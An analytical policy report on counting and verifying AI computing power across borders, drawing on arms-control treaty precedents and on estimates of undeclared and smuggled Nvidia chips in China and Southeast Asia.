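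A Malaysian-owned company now needs a licence to import eight H200s, enough to run a trillion-parameter model, but a developer can send it the model's weights without the licence that 4E091 would have required. The difference makes some sense, because officials can stop a shipment of chips at a port but have little chance of stopping a file transfer. But it also means export records will show where a model could run, but not where anyone has sent it.

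### Exclusions for defence and national security

The EU AI Act does not apply to AI systems supplied or used exclusively for military, defence or national-security purposes, whether the user is an army or a private contractor. The word "exclusively" narrows this exemption considerably. If a ministry uses a system to plan air strikes and a police force uses the same one to search for missing people, the Act covers the police use.

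The exclusion refers to AI systems, meaning finished products, while the reporting duties described above apply to general-purpose models. A developer that sells a model commercially in Europe must still notify the Commission, even if an army also has a copy, but it does not have to mention the army. It is less clear whether a developer must report a model built only for a defence ministry and never offered on the market. The developer could argue that it had not placed the model on the market, and the Commission would probably be reluctant to challenge a member state over national security, which the EU treaties leave to national governments.

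The Council of Europe's 2024 convention on AI does not cover matters of national defence. Its parties also do not have to apply it to activities that protect their national-security interests, provided those activities respect international law.

American state laws make narrower exceptions. California and New York exclude lawful activity of the federal government from their definitions of catastrophic risk. New York's definition of a "person" covers only nongovernmental bodies, so an army that trained its own model would not count as a frontier developer under that state's law. California's law also does not apply where it strictly conflicts with a contract between a developer and a federal agency.

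That last clause does not mention foreign governments. If a Californian developer promised the British defence ministry to keep a project secret, the contract would not override its duties to California, whereas a contract with the Pentagon could. This conflict might seldom arise in practice, because the law doesn't require developers to report who has copies. A developer may also remove details from its published documents to protect US national security, as long as it describes the kind of information removed and the reason, to the extent that security permits.

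Some secrecy is justified. A list of the models on an army's servers would help an enemy look for their weaknesses, and inspectors and parliamentary committees already oversee defence ministries. But these bodies each answer to one government. They don't give other countries a figure they can check, or tell a developer's home state what happened to a copy after delivery.

### Two systems supplied to NATO

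In April 2025 NATO announced that it had bought an AI system from the American company Palantir for Allied Command Operations, which runs its military operations. The system, Maven Smart System NATO, brings together battlefield data for commanders and includes language models. NATO said it made the purchase on 25 March and that the process had taken only six months. It did not publish the price or the number of installations.

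A company like Palantir can build a system around models that other companies developed. A model's developer may then have a contract with the system's supplier but not with the army that uses it. An outside researcher who asked only AI developers about their military customers could miss the arrangement. Counting both the developer's sale to the supplier and the supplier's sale to the army could record the same copy twice.

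In the second case, Google Cloud announced in November 2025 that NATO's communications agency had signed a multi-million-dollar contract to supply the alliance's Joint Analysis, Training and Education Centre in Poland with an "air-gapped" cloud. The cloud runs without a connection to the internet or to Google's network, so a developer couldn't remotely observe a copy of its model hosted there. Google didn't publish the number of chips or models involved.

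In both cases, the public learned of the supply because the buyer or seller chose to announce it. The announcements are good evidence that a contract exists, since it would be hard for either company to falsely claim NATO as a customer. They are weak evidence of how many copies exist, because a member state can buy the same products for its own forces under a separate contract and may choose not to disclose it.

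## Writing allies' holdings into an agreement between rivals

Suppose two rival states agree to limit or declare their AI computing power. Each has allies with data centres, companies with subsidiaries abroad, and customers who rent chips in countries that belong to neither side. An agreement that covers only the two states' territory would let either expand by building its next data centre somewhere else, while a broader one would affect governments and companies that never signed it.

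Negotiators of arms-control treaties dealt with similar problems by counting an ally's weapons together with its patron's, making the allies parties to the treaty, forbidding the two sides from transferring weapons or evading the treaty through other states, or accepting a separate pledge alongside the treaty.

### How the counting rule changes the totals

Suppose states A and B each accept a cap of 1 million H100-equivalents (one H100-equivalent is the computing capacity of one H100 chip). State A has 900,000 at home. Its companies own another 200,000 in an allied country, where local firms own 150,000 more. State B has 800,000 at home, and its companies rent 100,000 from an operator in a neutral country.

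| What the agreement counts | State A | State B |
|---|---|---|
| Chips on the state's own territory | 900,000 | 800,000 |
| Those, plus chips its companies own abroad | 1,100,000 | 800,000 |
| All of those, plus chips its companies rent abroad | 1,100,000 | 900,000 |
| All of those, plus chips that allies' own firms hold | 1,250,000 | 900,000 |

State A complies only under the first rule, while state B complies under all four. A would therefore want to count by territory, but would also want to include B's rented chips. The United States is more like A, since Richardson and colleagues found that its companies had a much larger share of data centres outside the United States than Chinese companies did. China, whose companies rent chips in Southeast Asia, is more like B.

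### Counting an ally's holdings with its patron's

A combined total gives the rival one figure for the whole alliance, and no ally has to sign anything. It also gives the patron a reason to watch what it supplies. But it makes the patron responsible for machines it doesn't own. If a French company's purchases pushed the American total over the cap, the US government couldn't order the company to sell.

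Negotiators would also have to decide who counts as an ally. Poland is an easy case because it belongs to NATO. The United Arab Emirates has American bases and chips but is not a NATO member, and Malaysia hosts computing power for both American and Chinese companies.

The United States refused to count allies' weapons in START I, the 1991 treaty that limited it and the Soviet Union to 6,000 nuclear warheads each on long-range missiles and bombers. Britain bought its submarine missiles from the United States. According to an official American analysis of the treaty, available from the Federation of American Scientists, US negotiators would accept no limits on this cooperation and insisted that the treaty did not apply to Britain's own nuclear forces.

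The Soviet Union signed anyway. It could do so because Britain had only a few hundred warheads, compared with the American 6,000. The allied country in the example above hosts 350,000 chips, more than a third as many as state A has at home, and a rival would find those much harder to ignore.

### Making the allies parties

An ally that signs the agreement takes on its own duties and can let inspectors in. The best precedent is the Treaty on Conventional Armed Forces in Europe (CFE), which the members of NATO and the Warsaw Pact signed in November 1990. Each country joined the treaty itself, and the treaty also set totals for each alliance. For example, each alliance could have 20,000 tanks in the treaty area, and its members divided that number among themselves.

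For AI, this approach would be most useful in countries that host chips for both rivals. If Malaysia were a party, it could declare every large cluster in the country, whether a Chinese company rented it or an American one owned it, and the rivals would not need to agree first on whose chips they were. But Malaysia would have to start collecting the information, and it would probably want something in return, such as easier access to chips. Each additional party also slows negotiations.

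The CFE Treaty also had a geographical gap. It covered the area from the Atlantic to the Ural Mountains, and before signing it the Soviet Union moved tens of thousands of tanks, guns and armoured vehicles east of the Urals, where the treaty's limits did not apply. After Western governments objected, the Soviet representative on the treaty's consultative body pledged on 14 June 1991 that Moscow would destroy or convert 6,000 tanks, 1,500 armoured vehicles and 7,000 artillery pieces from east of the Urals by the end of 1995. This political pledge was not part of the treaty, and it covered only some of the equipment that the Soviet Union had moved.

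A company could do the same with servers and would lose less by moving them. A tank in Siberia has to travel back before it can fight in Europe, whereas engineers can use a server abroad over a network as soon as it is running. An agreement on AI compute would therefore need a baseline date earlier than its signature, and each side would have to declare what it had sent abroad since that baseline date.

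### Forbidding transfers and circumvention

A third approach leaves allies out of the count but forbids the two sides from using them to get around the limits. SALT II, which the United States and the Soviet Union signed in 1979 to limit long-range nuclear weapons, does this in a short clause. Article XII, as given in the American Presidency Project's *United States-Soviet Union Treaty on the Limitation of Strategic Offensive Arms*, forbids each side to get around the treaty's limits, whether with another country's help or by some other means. Article XIII bars both sides from taking on international obligations that conflict with the treaty.

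SALT II doesn't define circumvention, and no article bans transfers to allies. The contents page of the Ford Library's *SALT Two Joint Draft Text* (1975) lists an article on non-circumvention followed by what appears to be one on non-transfer, so the negotiators seem to have considered a ban. In March 1979 the council of the Western European Union, a defence organisation of European states, answered a question about the treaty's consequences for European governments by noting that it was a bilateral agreement (WEU, 1979).

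The 1972 Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty was stricter. The United States and the Soviet Union promised not to transfer missile-defence systems to other states or deploy them outside their own territory. For AI compute, a ban on deployment abroad would matter more than a ban on transfers, because it would also cover hardware that a country placed abroad but still owned.

Neither clause would easily cover ByteDance's planned 36,000 chips in Malaysia. ByteDance rents the chips, so China has not transferred anything, and they would not count as a Chinese deployment unless the agreement defined renting as one. Under a clause like Article XII, Washington could accuse Beijing of circumventing the cap through Malaysia, and Beijing could reply that a private company had made an ordinary commercial contract. SALT II referred disputes like this to a standing US-Soviet commission, where either side could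 block a decision against it.

We also know little about how well Article XII would have worked. President Carter asked the Senate to delay its debate on SALT II after the Soviet invasion of Afghanistan, and the United States never ratified the treaty. Atomic Archive's *Strategic Arms Limitation Treaty II Treaty (1979)* explains that each side still had to avoid defeating the treaty's purpose until it made clear that it would not become a party.

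START I had a more detailed solution. It banned transfers of long-range nuclear weapons to other states, except under cooperation that already existed when the two sides signed. They acknowledged that only one such arrangement existed, between the United States and Britain. The supplier still had to notify the other side of these transfers, according to FAS's copy of the American analysis.

This is probably the most useful of the old clauses for AI. The United States could keep supplying an ally without counting the ally's chips, and China would learn how many had gone there. But START I had to exempt only one partnership, between two governments, while an AI agreement would have to list many, including company contracts with confidential terms, such as the one between Microsoft and G42. Notices would also be less reliable for model weights, because a rival has little chance of noticing an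 unreported file transfer.

### A pledge alongside the treaty

The Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces (INF) Treaty of December 1987 eliminated American and Soviet ground-launched missiles with ranges between 500 and 5,500 kilometres. The two countries had destroyed 2,692 missiles by June 1991, according to the historian Stephan Kieninger. The United States withdrew from the treaty in 2019, after Russia began deploying a missile that violated it.

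West Germany nearly held up the agreement, although it was not part of the negotiations. Since the 1960s it had owned 72 Pershing IA missiles, with nuclear warheads that the United States controlled. The missiles' range of 720 kilometres would have put them in the banned class, and the Soviet Union wanted the treaty to include them. West Germany refused, and a Defence Ministry spokesman said that it would keep the missiles while it faced superior Soviet conventional forces, according to the Los Angeles Times' *The World* (1987). The United States maintained that the missiles belonged to West Germany and that a bilateral treaty could not cover them.

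On 26 August 1987 Chancellor Helmut Kohl offered to give them up. A White House statement in the Reagan Library (1987) lists his conditions as Washington understood them:

- the two superpowers would agree to eliminate their own INF missiles worldwide
- they would settle the remaining questions about verification to everyone's satisfaction
- they would ratify the treaty and bring it into force
- they would actually destroy the missiles on the agreed timetable

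In the same statement, the White House repeated that the German missiles "have not been and will not be a matter for discussion" between the superpowers. This let each government keep its legal position. The United States had not bargained away an ally's weapons, and West Germany had made its own decision. The Soviet Union would get the missiles removed without winning the argument about who could negotiate over them.

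Time reported that Soviet spokesman Gennadi Gerasimov welcomed Kohl's offer but asked for a specific American commitment to eliminate the warheads under the treaty. The request was sensible, because the Soviet Union could hold the United States to a treaty but could not hold West Germany to a statement at a press conference. West Germany gave up some of its conditions. In September, after the superpowers reached agreement in principle, the Los Angeles Times' *Bonn to Dismantle Missiles Early* reported that West Germany would act sooner than Kohl had first offered.

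Washington could not have counted on this pledge in advance. In *West German Politics, the INF Treaty, and the Popular Dynamics of Peace*, the historian Philipp Gassert attributes it mainly to West German domestic politics. The public and Kohl's liberal coalition partner had turned towards disarmament. Kohl also wanted the East German leader, Erich Honecker, to visit Bonn, and his government knew that Moscow would not allow the trip if he kept the missiles. That summer the Reagan administration had been pressing West Germany to modernise them.

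The missiles were also old and losing their military value, so they were relatively easy to give up. An ally might similarly offer to scrap H100s that it was about to replace with faster chips. A rival would gain more from a promise covering the ally's total capacity, including future purchases.

A pledge also doesn't help with weapons that the other side doesn't know about. In 1990 Western governments learned that three Soviet allies had SS-23 missiles, a type the INF Treaty required the Soviet Union to destroy.

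A rival can tie a pledge more closely to the agreement by replying that it is relying on the pledge. Two days before the signing of SALT II, the Soviet leader Leonid Brezhnev gave Carter a written statement about the Backfire bomber and confirmed that the Soviet Union would not build more than 30 a year. Carter replied that the United States was entering the agreement on the basis of those commitments, according to the record from FAS (1979). If the United Arab Emirates promised to limit its computing power, China could reply in the same way. If the Emirates broke the promise, China would have a recorded reason to reconsider its own obligations, even though the Emirates had not signed the agreement.

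### What proposed AI agreements would do

The most detailed proposal that includes provisions for countries outside the agreement is *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025). It comes from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, an American non-profit that argues that AI far beyond human ability could cause human extinction. Its draft treaty, led by the United States and China, would ban training runs above 10²⁴ FLOP and require approval for smaller runs above 10²² FLOP.

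The proposed agreement would bring in as many countries as possible and cut off the rest. Under Article I, "only Parties to the Agreement" could run large AI operations under supervision or own chips that might be dangerous if unsupervised. Parties would also have to assist, or at least not impede, reasonable measures to prevent such development in countries outside the agreement, starting with export controls on chips and the machines that make them.

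Article V would give each party 120 days to move every cluster of more than 16 H100-equivalents "within their jurisdiction" into declared facilities. That threshold is about 253,000 in aggregate TPP; the American rule on rented computing power starts at 12 million, some 47 times as much. Each party would also submit a register and update it at least every 90 days. Any transfer of AI chips, at home or abroad, would require 14 days' notice to the coalition's technical body and its approval.

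| Information required in the register | What it would show about chips abroad |
|---|---|
| Location | The host country and site |
| Type and quantity | The total capacity there |
| Serial numbers or other identifiers, where available | Whether the same chip appears in two registers |
| Connections between chips | Whether they can work together as a cluster |

Article V does not require a register to list a cluster's owner or user. If Malaysia joined, its register would show ByteDance's cluster but would not have to name ByteDance. The omission matters less than it would under national caps, because the draft restricts what anyone may do with a large cluster. If Malaysia stayed out, the coalition could refuse to send more chips, but the chips already there would keep running.

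Jurisdiction is a harder problem, and it is not among the 20 terms that Article II defines. Malaysia has jurisdiction over the building, China has some legal authority over ByteDance, and the United States applies its export rules to Nvidia's chips anywhere in the world. All three might declare the same cluster, or none might because each expects another to do it. Serial numbers would reveal duplicate declarations but not a missing one.

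Allies might also dislike how the draft distributes power. The United States and China would be the first members of an executive council, and each could veto the technical body's decisions. Inspectors from both countries would have to approve every training run above 10²² FLOP in person. A British laboratory would therefore need Chinese permission for a run that 16 H100s could finish in about a week. Scher and colleagues expect that the two powers could bring in nearly every other country through their influence, access to AI infrastructure and, if necessary, sanctions. They concede that the political will for such an agreement does not exist today.

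They propose a separate arrangement for Taiwan, which makes most of the world's AI chips. Taiwan is not a party to the nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT), but it allows inspections of its nuclear facilities under an agreement with the United States and the International Atomic Energy Agency. It could accept AI inspections under a similar agreement. Other places that cannot or will not sign could do the same if they had a patron that both rivals would deal with.

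An earlier draft, *An international treaty to implement a global compute cap* (2023), also borrowed principles from the NPT. The NPT has 191 parties, but India, Pakistan and Israel built nuclear weapons without joining it, and North Korea built them after leaving. Wide membership of a compute treaty would leave fewer places where computing power could escape a limit, but would not eliminate them. Scher and colleagues estimate that a deal without worldwide enforcement would last only until the next closest developer caught up, probably in a couple of years.

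In *Verification for International AI Governance*, a report from Oxford University, Harack, Trager and colleagues examine whether the parties could check such an agreement. They judge that states could already verify agreements to share AI chips, provided the sender can tolerate the risk of misuse. They think states cannot yet verify rules about what data centres compute, but could within a few years if governments invested in special equipment.

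Harack and colleagues find that the recipient in a chip-sharing agreement has to convince the sender that it is using the chips as promised. In an agreement between rivals, it would also have to convince the sender's opponent, which is much harder. They also assume, as a deliberately pessimistic case, that developers will be able to train large models across several sites with little loss of efficiency. If so, an exemption for small data centres in allied countries could become a serious gap.

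### The US-China dialogue

The United States and China are not negotiating anything like these drafts. *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* (Berkowitz, 2026) reports that after President Xi Jinping visited Washington in September 2026, the White House announced a "Super Intelligence Dialogue" that would meet by November. The two sides also agreed to set up a channel for communicating about AI incidents. The White House did not specify which incidents would justify using it, what information the two would exchange or when it would open, according to *ΗΠΑ και Κίνα συμφώνησαν σε κανάλι επικοινωνίας για περιστατικά ΤΝ* (InfoCom, 2026).

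The topics officials have named all concern safety. Yeni Şafak's *China calls US AI dialogue 'important pathway' for global governance* reports that Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent mentioned AI agents that escape human control and the spread of cyber and biological weapons capabilities to non-state groups. In November he added the exchange of good practice in testing models before release, according to *US, China Launch New AI Dialogue* (2026), from the Russian state news agency Sputnik.

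The presidents met again in Shenzhen on 19 November. The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* reports Bessent's statement afterwards that the two had agreed humans should always take part in military decisions involving AI. Trump said that he and Xi would establish "joint guardrails", but WGCU's *Trump touts meeting with Xi and Putin but offers few results* (2026) reports that he gave no details. Neither account describes a formal session of the dialogue.

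The topics made public do not include computing power in third countries. The two governments might have discussed it privately, but their public actions suggest they are far from a joint approach. Washington issued its rule on rented computing power on its own, three days before the Shenzhen meeting, and China's foreign and commerce ministries both opposed it, according to *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-US relations* (2026) in Global Times, a Chinese state newspaper.

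Trump also said on 20 November that he would not allow American companies to build data centres outside the United States. If he enforced that, fewer American chips would be abroad, so a count by territory would miss fewer of them. It would be a sharp change of policy, since his administration had approved chip exports to American companies in the Emirates four months earlier.

Several outside experts told VOA (*US, China plan AI incident channel*) that the United States and China might agree on how to notify each other of incidents but were not expected to discuss comprehensive governance. Paul Triolo, a consultant on Chinese technology policy, said each government would first need a domestic system that required companies to report serious incidents. Such reports could reveal some foreign data centres if they included the incident's location, but only after something had gone wrong there.

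### Where chips differ from missiles

Kohl could promise to dismantle the Pershings because they belonged to the West German state. Private companies own most AI chips, so a government that signs an agreement also needs laws that bind those companies. Such laws have worked before. In 1998 Congress passed one that applied the Chemical Weapons Convention to American industry. For AI chips, Scher and colleagues suggest that the United States could use its power to take private property for public purposes if it pays compensation. That power would do little about a subsidiary's machines in Singapore, where Singapore's law applies.

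Renting makes it harder to assign a chip to one country. A missile has one owner and stands in one place, but a Chinese developer could rent a cluster in Thailand in the morning and an American developer could rent the same cluster in the afternoon. Instead of counting chips, negotiators could count the hours each customer uses. They would then need the operator's usage records, whereas they can count missile launchers from satellite pictures alone.

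Operators can also change what chips are used for without any visible sign. SALT II relied on visible differences between weapons, and it counted every launcher of a type that either side had tested with an intercontinental missile. If a state converted a missile silo to a more restricted type, the silo counted as that type from the stage of work that "first definitely indicates" the conversion. Switching a cluster from answering customers' questions to training a new model has no comparable stage, because the operator just loads different software, which can take minutes.

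An AI agreement could still copy the rule about types and count every powerful chip as if its owner were using it for training. Scher and colleagues do roughly this by covering any cluster above a certain size. But a hospital's or bank's cluster would then count too, and an ally that uses its chips mostly for civilian work would have less reason to join.

The patron also has less control over its ally with chips than it had with missiles. The United States controlled the Pershings' warheads, so it could have ended their nuclear role without West Germany's consent, which is why Moscow kept asking Washington for a commitment. Once an ally's chips are running, they don't need a component that Washington controls, so Washington could only withhold future supplies.

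## Estimating undeclared computing power

No export agency or treaty body will receive a declaration for every chip. Analysts estimate how many chips are unaccounted for by taking the number that makers have shipped and subtracting those that have been located or retired. For a single country, the number shipped is imports plus domestic production, minus re-exports. All of these numbers are estimates, so the result is uncertain too.

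### A worked balance

The figures in this table are illustrative. A standard error is the typical size of an estimate's error, and the true value lies within one standard error of the estimate about two times in three.

| Entry | Chips | Standard error | Share of the squared error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shipped | 100,000 | 5,000 | 32% |
| Located | 70,000 | 7,000 | 63% |
| Retired | 5,000 | 2,000 | 5% |
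| Remainder | 25,000 | about 8,800 | |

Independent errors partly cancel, so the analyst squares them, adds the squares and takes the square root: √(5,000² + 7,000² + 2,000²) ≈ 8,800. A 95% range extends 1.96 standard errors to either side, which gives roughly 8,000 to 42,000 chips. The standard error is only 5% of the total for the shipment count but 35% for the remainder, because the remainder is a small difference between large numbers.

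The table also shows that better data on located chips would help most. Halving the error in that figure would narrow the range to about 12,000 to 38,000, while halving the error in the shipment figure would barely change it, giving about 10,000 to 40,000.

With a standard error of 8,800 chips, a remainder must exceed about 17,000 chips for an analyst to distinguish it from zero at the usual 95% confidence level. If a country hid 10,000 chips and the analyst accounted for all the others, the balance would usually not reveal the hidden chips.

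The calculation assumes that each estimate is as likely to be too high as too low. That is doubtful for located chips, since an analyst is more likely to miss a site than to count one that doesn't exist. If the count of located chips is too low, the true remainder is probably smaller than the calculated one.

### Where the figures come from

Chip makers rarely publish how many chips they have sold. The most detailed public estimates come from Epoch AI, a research institute. Its *AI Chip Sales Documentation* (You, Somala and Edelman, 2025) estimates Nvidia's sales by dividing the company's quarterly revenue among chip models, then dividing each model's share by its estimated price.

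Estimates of how many chips Nvidia has sold depend heavily on the assumed price. You et al. estimate that Nvidia's Hopper generation, the H100 and H200, brought in about $126 billion through October 2025, excluding the versions made for China. That is 4.2 million chips at $30,000 each, or 5 million at $25,000. Jensen Huang, Nvidia's chief executive, said the company had shipped 4 million, and the full model gives 4.3 million.

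That agreement is weaker evidence than it looks, because You and colleagues raised their price assumptions slightly after fixing a software bug left their count above Huang's. The newer Blackwell chips are a better test of the model, which estimates 2.54 million of them, about 15% fewer than the 3 million Huang disclosed.

Estimates for other makers are weaker. The US Commerce Department put Huawei's 2025 output at 200,000 Ascend chips, while the research firm SemiAnalysis projected about 805,000. You et al. suspect that the department counted only chips made entirely within China, and they use 800,000. For Amazon's Trainium2 chips, they judged that two data centres holding about 1.3 million had roughly half of all those deployed, which implies a total of about 2.5 million. Subtracting the two sites from that total would leave 1.2 million, but this would only reproduce the assumption that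 half the chips were elsewhere.

Across all makers, the 90% ranges in Epoch AI's *AI Chip Sales* mostly run from about two-thirds to 1.5 times the central figure. That is much wider than the 5% standard error in the worked balance implies. An analyst could probably get the error down to 5% only with access to the makers' own records.

Figures for chips whose locations are known come from company announcements, satellite pictures, permits and inspections. Epoch AI's *AI Chip Owners* notes that Epoch's map of large data centres covers only a minority of the world's estimated AI computing power. Coverage of China is especially thin. Staff at the Federal Reserve (2026) used Epoch's data on Chinese clusters and treated the totals as lower bounds, because the data included only verified systems and China reveals little about its computing infrastructure.

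Chip retirements are the least documented entry. Epoch doesn't subtract them because it considers most of the world's chips too new to have worn out. You et al. think a typical chip lasts between three and six years. The omission matters more for a country that bought most of its chips before export controls tightened in 2022, since many of those could now be out of service.

### Why a remainder is not proof of concealment

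Nvidia records revenue when it delivers to its immediate customer, which may be a company that assembles servers. The assembler must then ship the machines, and the buyer needs weeks or months to install them. In a fast-growing market, many of the chips sold are therefore not yet installed. According to Epoch AI's *AI chips*, the computing power of newly sold chips doubles every nine months. If sales had always grown at that rate, about a fifth of all the computing power ever sold would have been sold in the last three months. A three-month delay could therefore explain some 20,000 of the 25,000 missing chips in the worked balance.

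Other chips are in places that nobody has tried to catalogue. Universities, banks and small cloud companies own clusters too small to appear in a survey of large sites, and operators keep spare chips. Epoch attributes a significant minority of the world's AI computing power to "Other" owners, a category it calculates partly by subtraction.

Analysts can also make mistakes. In April 2026, Epoch AI's *Changelog* (2026) recorded that the institute had failed to subtract the Nvidia chips owned by Oracle, an American cloud company, from its "Other" category. The error inflated the world total by about 1 million H100-equivalents, or around 5%, which is more than Epoch's central estimate of all the computing power smuggled into China.

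Counting errors can lead analysts to underestimate undeclared computing power as well as overestimate it. If an analyst counts the same cluster under both its owner and its tenant, the located total rises and the remainder shrinks, perhaps to zero, even though some chips are missing.

Evidence about particular machines is much stronger. The Rakyat Post reports that in late November 2026 the Taiwanese server maker Gigabyte said it had used serial numbers to trace a rack of 72 Blackwell chips found in Shanghai to a Malaysian customer, which had received the rack as a sample a year earlier. Gigabyte said it had the required export permits and a signed promise not to resell to restricted destinations. An analyst drawing up a balance for Malaysia would have counted those chips in the remainder, or in the located total if the analyst had relied on the customer's word.

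### What electricity use can add

Power data provide a check that doesn't depend on sales records. An H100 is rated at a maximum of 700 watts and a B200 at 1,000. The servers' ordinary processors, memory and networking equipment also draw power, as does cooling, so Epoch AI uses a rule of thumb that a data centre draws roughly twice the rated power of its AI chips.

The table applies these figures to a site with a 50-megawatt connection. The split between servers and cooling is illustrative, but together they double the power per chip, in line with Epoch's rule.

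| Assumption, each added to the one above | H100s | B200s |
|---|---|---|
| All power goes to the chips | 71,400 | 50,000 |
| Other server equipment adds half as much again | 47,600 | 33,300 |
| Cooling and electrical losses add a third to that | 35,700 | 25,000 |
| The site uses only 60% of its connection | 21,400 | 15,000 |

An analyst who knows only that the site has 50 megawatts could therefore reasonably estimate anything from 15,000 to 36,000 chips. Computing power also depends on the type of chip. A B200 performs about 2.3 times as many operations per second as an H100, so 25,000 B200s are equivalent to about 57,000 H100s. At the same power, the building with B200s has more computing capacity despite having fewer chips.

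Tom's Hardware's *Malaysia plans new law using data center power consumption* makes similar objections to Malaysia's plan to compare chip imports with electricity use. Chips may not draw their rated power under real workloads, and cooling efficiency varies between buildings. The article concludes that reliable verification would require physical audits or some way to track individual processors.

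Power data can't give an exact chip count, but it can expose large discrepancies. Suppose an operator imports 30,000 B200s for a single site. By Epoch's rule, they would need about 60 megawatts when fully in use. If the meter still showed only 20 megawatts a year later, the site could be running about 10,000 of them at full power. Differences in cooling could not plausibly explain a gap that large. The other 20,000 might be idle or still in boxes, so an inspector would have to visit the site to find out.

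Meter readings are better evidence for this purpose than the size of the grid connection, because they remove the guess in the last row of the table. Available power also limits how many chips a site can run. A site with 50 megawatts cannot run 100,000 H100s at their rated power, because the chips alone would need 70 megawatts.

### Estimates of chip stocks and owners

In January 2026, the first edition of Epoch's sales database put the world's AI computing power at more than 15 million H100-equivalents, according to The Decoder's *Global AI compute hits 15 million H100 equivalents, Epoch AI finds*. The April correction implies a total of around 20 million. Epoch has continued to update the database, most recently on 24 November.

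Epoch AI estimates that five American companies (Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle) owned 71% of this computing power at the end of 2025. A separate database from October 2026 uses customs records to estimate where chips ended up. According to Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI*, it attributes 72% of the total since 2022 to the United States and about 10% to China, including chips China makes itself.

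The two American figures are close only by coincidence. The 71% includes chips the five companies own in other countries, and the 72% includes all chips in the United States, whoever owns them, so subtracting one from the other would not show how much American companies hold abroad. An analyst would need the owner and location of each cluster to work that out, but Epoch says location is outside the scope of its ownership estimates. Epoch also credits rented chips to the cloud company, so the servers ByteDance leases in Malaysia would not count as ByteDance's.

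Epoch left smuggled chips out of its ownership figures until 30 April 2026, when it added an estimate of Nvidia chips smuggled into mainland China. A reader who compares China's share before and after that date could mistake the change in method for growth.

### Estimates of smuggled chips

Smuggling estimates fall into two groups, documented cases and statistical models, and the results differ by a factor of several hundred or more.

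C4ADS, an American non-profit that gets most of its funding from the US government, published *Covert Compute* (2026) on 9 September. Its researchers searched Chinese government records, Southeast Asian trade data and company registers for restricted Nvidia chips. They found that Chinese universities and research institutes had bought at least 56 of the chips, worth $1.7 million, as part of much larger contracts. C4ADS's *AI Chips Fact Sheet* (2026) dates the contracts to between 1 July 2025 and 15 January 2026. The trade data recorded 50 shipments worth about $13.4 million that went through Vietnam, India and Malaysia to Hong Kong and China between 2023 and 2025. *Covert Compute* also examines the ownership of Megaspeed.

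At about $30,000 each, the average price in the university contracts, the shipments would contain only some 440 chips. C4ADS counted only chips that a document mentioned explicitly, and says its findings almost certainly understate the true volume of smuggling.

A few large transactions can dominate such a count. Tom's Hardware's *Investigation details how billions' worth of export-restricted Nvidia AI chips are sold* reports that one Hong Kong company traded $8.7 million of chips on one day in March 2025, about two-thirds of the shipments' total value. Some high-value records also lacked weights or freight costs, or listed suspiciously round import values. The evidence for the university purchases is stronger because a contract names a buyer and a product.

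The models include estimates of chips that nobody has documented. The Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a Washington think tank, estimated that smugglers took between 10,000 and several hundred thousand chips into China in 2024, with a median of about 140,000. The median number of chips would have supplied about 10% of the training capacity China acquired that year, but estimates of that share ranged from 1% to 40% (CNAS, 2025).

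Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026) estimates chip smuggling to China through the end of 2025 in two ways. The diversion estimate starts with alleged cases from indictments and news reports, which together involve chips equivalent to about 282,000 H100s. Epoch reduced this total to allow for false allegations and chips that never reached China, then raised it to allow for undetected cases. The median estimate was 530,000 H100-equivalents.

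The adjustment for undetected cases affects the estimate most. Before any discount for false allegations, 282,000 would become about 350,000 if investigators had detected 80% of smuggling, and 2.8 million if they had detected 10%. Epoch used a median detection rate of 25%, influenced by figures for tax evasion and corporate fraud, but nobody knows whether those crimes are a good guide to chip smuggling.

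Almost 90% of the list comes from two cases: an American indictment of employees of the server maker Supermicro, and reports about chips missing from Megaspeed's data centres. Courts have not tested most of the allegations. Megaspeed denies wrongdoing, and Epoch allowed for the possibility that none of the missing chips went to China.

The resale estimate starts from the Chinese market. Following the CNAS method, Epoch multiplied a range for the number of vendors by a range for each vendor's annual sales, about 200 to 12,000 chips for most of the period. It then added chips that buyers had arranged to import without a vendor. The median estimate was 700,000. The evidence includes a Financial Times investigation that found at least $1 billion of Nvidia chips on sale in three months of 2025, which Epoch converts to about 24,000 chips. Nvidia told the newspaper there was no evidence of diversion,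 according to PC Gamer's *Financial Times report suggests chip smugglers shifted an alleged $1 billion*.

Epoch averaged random draws from the two models, giving more weight to the diversion model, and reached a combined median of 660,000 H100-equivalents. Averaging narrowed the range, which is fully justified only if the two models' errors are independent. Both models use much of the same investigative reporting, so the combined range is probably too narrow.

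ChinaTalk, a newsletter on Chinese technology, gives a lower figure for the same period. Its figure in the table comes from Epoch's comparison of the models.

| Source | What it covers | Central figure | Range |
|---|---|---|---|
| C4ADS | University purchases, July 2025 to January 2026 | 56 chips | A minimum, with no upper estimate |
| CNAS | Smuggling in 2024 | 140,000 chips | 10,000 to several hundred thousand |
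| ChinaTalk | Smuggling through 2025 | 452,000 H100-equivalents | 194,000 to 1.3 million |
| Epoch AI | Smuggling through 2025 | 660,000 H100-equivalents | 290,000 to 1.6 million |

About half of the difference between Epoch's and ChinaTalk's estimates of computing power comes from the number of chips, and the rest comes from the mix of chips. Epoch's central count is about 466,000 chips, less than a quarter above ChinaTalk's 378,000. Epoch also assumed that about half the chips smuggled in 2025 were Blackwells, each equivalent to more than two H100s, so the gap in computing power is about twice as large as the gap in chip numbers. ChinaTalk built on the CNAS figure for 2024 and Epoch adapted part of the CNAS method, so agreement among the three models is weaker support than it would be if they had used separate evidence.

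They also measure smuggling against different totals. Epoch says 660,000 would be roughly a third of China's computing power, excluding what Chinese companies rent abroad. ChinaTalk's *How Much Compute Does China Have?* includes rented chips and estimates a total of about 2.8 million H100-equivalents. Epoch's figure would be a little under a quarter of that total.

Customs records offer another check. China recorded $3.8 billion of server imports from Malaysia in 2024 and 2025, while Malaysia recorded only $0.6 billion of exports, a gap that Epoch AI calls consistent with smuggling. Two countries can record the same trade differently for innocent reasons, such as goods passing through a third port, but false declarations would also produce this gap. *Malaysia seizes servers with advanced AI chips suspected of violating export controls* (Associated Press, 2026) reports that in October 2026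 Malaysian customs seized 30 AI servers at Kuala Lumpur's airport that the shipper had declared as electrical components. If they had got through, Malaysia's figures would not have counted them as servers. Importers in China have less reason to misdeclare them, because selling these chips is legal there.

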